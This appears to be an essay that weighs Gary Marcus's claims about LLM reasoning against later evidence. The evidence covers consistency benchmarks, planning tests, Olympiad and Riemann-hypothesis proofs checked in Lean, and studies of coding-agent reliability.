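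Marcus himself pointed out that people fail at these puzzles too, and he accepted that many would go wrong with eight disks. But he argued that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, and that general AI should combine human adaptability with that reliability. That is a reasonable goal for AI, but it is a different standard from the one in his 2024 post. If failing at eight disks shows that a model can't reason formally, it shows the same about people who fail. Marcus is right if the failure shows only that the model is less reliable than a computer program, but few of his critics would disagree with that.

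### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study published in November 2026 by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how consistent current models are. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The researchers deliberately favoured questions that models get wrong, building each group from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. The models had no external tools.

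The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Chance alone would produce most of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. The drop therefore gives Marcus only weak evidence that small changes confuse the best models, though they still make mistakes that a careful person wouldn't. Weaker models were much less consistent, and the largest gap between being right at least once and being right every time was 80 points.

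Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, on tasks such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Extra reasoning helped much less with these tasks than with text. These errors show a real weakness, but Marcus's 2024 claim was about a different one, the failure to apply rules to information the model already had.

### Does fixing the examples fix the cause?

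Marcus's critics say that later models keep solving the problems he has listed as failures. He replies that developers can fix individual failures without fixing their cause. Once a problem is famous, it can end up in the training data, and a model may then learn to solve it without learning anything more general.

Nezhurina and colleagues showed that this can happen. They trained a small Llama model on examples of the original Alice puzzle, and its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions. But the model did badly on a very similar puzzle about both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out after the original puzzle became public, showed the same pattern without any extra training by the researchers. They suspect that the puzzle had leaked into its training data but can't confirm it.

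The planning results are much harder to explain this way. Corrêa and colleagues generated new problems, many far larger than PlanBench's, so no model could have memorised the answers. Developers may well have trained their models on many similar planning problems, and GPT-5 did worse when names were randomised, which suggests that it had learned something less general than the rules. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse on the problem types it didn't recognise, which is close to what Marcus said such systems could not achieve. He wrote in the 2024 post that he would want "a lot more than hand-waving" before believing that a solution compatible with LLMs was within reach, and these results provide that, at least for planning.

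## Do AI proofs and coding agents refute Marcus or bear him out?

The strongest evidence against Marcus comes from mathematics. In 2025 AI systems solved contest problems at the level of the best secondary-school pupils, and in 2026 they began to prove theorems that no one had been able to prove.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest, which was enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language for people to grade, and OpenAI's researchers said that their model had no tools or internet access. A year earlier DeepMind had reached only silver standard, with systems that relied on a symbolic geometry program and on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every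 step of a proof. DeepMind did better after dropping the symbolic parts, although the problems and the underlying model had changed too. Harmonic, a start-up, also reached gold standard in 2025, with a system that did use Lean. Google gave its model some worked solutions and general hints, but the models found the proofs. Marcus acknowledged the achievement. Quanta Magazine quotes him and Ernest Davis as writing that even very successful mathematicians may mention such a medal on their CVs all their lives.

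In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved in one shot the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377, most of them from a single prompt, while *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives a count of 706. The human share was small. People chose the problems, and the models drew on mathematics that people had published, but OpenAI's papers list no human authors.

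The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved much more human work. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and this determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean.

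The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers confirmed that Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Matching the theorem to Mathlib's statement matters because a Lean file can give a famous name to a theorem that is subtly easier to prove.

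*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge described how he and Claude had divided the work. Alpöge had a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas could be combined, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be, a suggestion Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

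### Marcus's replies

Marcus had begun to cite such successes as support for his view before most of them happened. In July 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he pointed out that OpenAI's o3 writes Python programs and runs them in an ordinary interpreter. xAI's Grok 4 scored much higher on a hard exam when it had tools, and Marcus called the graph of those results one of the most vindicating things he had ever seen. But the tools included the internet as well as Python, so the graph doesn't show how much of the gain came from symbol manipulation. In 2026 he made a similar point about Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, calling it "NOT a pure LLM".

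He was more cautious about the October results. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the new system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or it might be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where answers can be checked. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate, and he asked whether the model had produced each proof in one go or had gone back and forth with Lean. That question matters because the two possibilities have quite different implications for his argument.

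In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had done it alone. He wrote that it had needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, along with Lean and more than two million lines of Mathlib that people had built up over years. He compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

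Marcus is right about the human guidance. *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, also judged that the proof seems to have needed its human guide, but contrasted it with other recent AI results, which apparently did not. Marcus's reply therefore applies to the most famous theorem but not to the hundreds of less famous ones. In an intermediate case from August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked to, but found a new result about the Riemann zeta function on the way. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians did.

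The Deep Blue comparison is weaker. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude does mathematics, writes software and answers questions about history. Deep Blue also searched through moves under explicit rules, which made it much closer to the symbolic tradition than to an LLM. Claude's skill in mathematics may still not carry over to other fields, a possibility Williams takes seriously, but Deep Blue is little evidence either way.

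### Three things "symbolic" can mean

Much of this dispute depends on where the symbolic processing happens. A network might learn rules and apply them internally, it might call an outside program such as a Python interpreter to do a calculation, or a checker such as Lean might accept or reject its output. Marcus counts all three in his favour, but they are evidence for different claims.

Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* was about how the mind itself represents the world. As he summarises it in his post on o3 and Grok 4, the book held that three things are indispensable: operations over variables; structured representations, which distinguish "horse rides astronaut" from "astronaut rides horse"; and a way to tell individuals from kinds. The infants in his experiments had no external tools and no one checking their answers.

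So o3's use of Python shows that symbolic programs are useful to LLMs, as Marcus had said about hybrids since at least 2018, but it doesn't confirm the book's main argument. He partly concedes the difference in the same post, where he says that the network writing the code still depends heavily on similarity to its training examples, that AI needs far more integration than a "mere bolt-on", and that leaving LLMs at the core may be a mistake.

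The unit distance result is a better test of the book. When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether the model had used Lean, he replied that humans don't use Lean when they reason. This suggests that the network worked without an external program or checker, but outsiders can't confirm this in detail because OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning. If the network did work unaided, it may have learned to manipulate variables internally, in which case Marcus was right that reasoning needs symbols but wrong to expect that standard networks would not acquire them. Or it may have managed without symbols, in which case he was wrong that reasoning needs them. I don't see a third possibility that leaves his 2024 explanation intact, and nobody has examined the model's internals closely enough to say which of these two is true.

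A checker does something else again. It certifies a proof but doesn't find one. It can, however, make finding one far easier. Suppose a proof has n lemmas (intermediate results) and a model proves each one correctly with probability p. If nothing tells good attempts from bad ones, the chance that the whole proof is right is pⁿ, as with the long plans, which for 100 lemmas and p = 0.5 is about 1 in 10³⁰. If a checker tests each lemma separately, the model can try each one again until it passes, and

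average number of attempts = n/p,

which is only 200. But if p is zero for even one lemma, the checker can't help, because the mathematical idea has to come from somewhere else.

Both sides can claim the Riemann proof because Claude and Alpöge came up with the ideas and Lean made the result reliable. Developers can also use a checker during training to reward a model for proofs that pass. A model trained that way may later do well without the checker, and its performance then depends on what the network has learned.

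Critics say Marcus has broadened his claim so much that any LLM with a code tool confirms it. He answers that he never rejected neural networks, and calls the idea that he did "a commonly-repeated strawman". In 2018 he described deep learning as one tool among many, comparing it to a power screwdriver for people who also need hammers and wrenches. He also quotes the machine learning researcher François Chollet, who considers it universally accepted that an LLM with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic.

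Marcus has defined hybrids broadly since at least 2020, so the record supports him against the charge of inconsistency. The critics' better point is that his claim has become too easy to confirm. Claude Code could not have counted against him however well it worked, because any coding agent has to edit files and run programs and therefore contains ordinary symbolic code.

### Do right answers come from sound steps?

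Two other studies add to the reasons, after Kambhampati's experiment in which wrong working did no harm, to suspect that models can be right without reasoning soundly. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots could replace readable working. In a 2025 study from Northeastern University and Berkeley, between 30% and 60% of the "thinking steps" of leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. Kambhampati hypothesises that the models do "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching, and that the written steps help mainly by making it easier for the model to retrieve information.

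These findings show that the reasoning a model writes out is a poor record of what happens inside it, but not that the internal process is unsound. They come mostly from small or open models, and the researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that such results may not carry over to the latest ones. Bubeck dismissed Apple's earlier results as the product of a training quirk that newer models lack.

Proofs also differ from the maths questions in these studies. A model can get a number right by luck or by a bad method, but in a proof the steps are the answer. However Claude arrived at the Riemann proof, every step in it follows from earlier ones by explicit rules, and a network that only imitated the look of proofs would not get millions of lines past Lean. Kambhampati's account could still be partly right, since a model might retrieve fragments of known arguments and fit them together until they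 pass. Human mathematicians do some of that as well. A proof also doesn't show whether the model would apply the same rules as carefully on a task where nothing rejects its mistakes.

### Can anyone build reliable agents on LLMs?

That question matters most for claim (b), that there is no way to build reliable agents on this foundation. In July 2025 Marcus was still writing that code agents "inevitably fall apart" on more complex tasks that require reasoning. The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with this, because a Lean proof is computer code, and Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files without an error (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided the work and Lean reports every faulty step, so the conditions were unusually favourable for coding, but the result still shows that "inevitably" was wrong.

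For ordinary software, the best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. In November 2025 it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate, with wide uncertainty, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Agents have improved a great deal since then and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The higher success rate is still more relevant to claim (b), because neither Marcus nor anyone else would call an agent that fails half the time reliable.

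A failure does less harm if somebody notices it. Tests and compilers help catch failures in software, and Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, both told Quanta that the best systems work partly because normal software guides and verifies them. But tests check only some of what matters. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready to use as it stood, which the test score alone would not have shown. That model is long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

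Something similar can happen even in mathematics. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof does not match the written proof published with it. Lean can check the formal proof, but not whether a model translated the argument faithfully from English.

Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he seems to have been right. His evidence that agents remain unreliable elsewhere is weaker. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he cited studies that found little return on companies' AI spending, and wrote that the systems are still poor at following instructions. Returns depend on prices and how companies organise their work as well as on reliability. He also speculated that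 AI-written code might have caused a large Microsoft outage.

Another of Marcus's guesses was about Tesla's robotaxis, but their record would be weak evidence about LLMs even if Tesla published all of it, because the software that drives the cars is not a chatbot or a coding agent. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and it started offering some rides without one in January 2026. In its 2025 crash reports to the federal regulator, Tesla withheld the descriptions of what had happened, which fits Marcus's expectation that systematic data would not appear.
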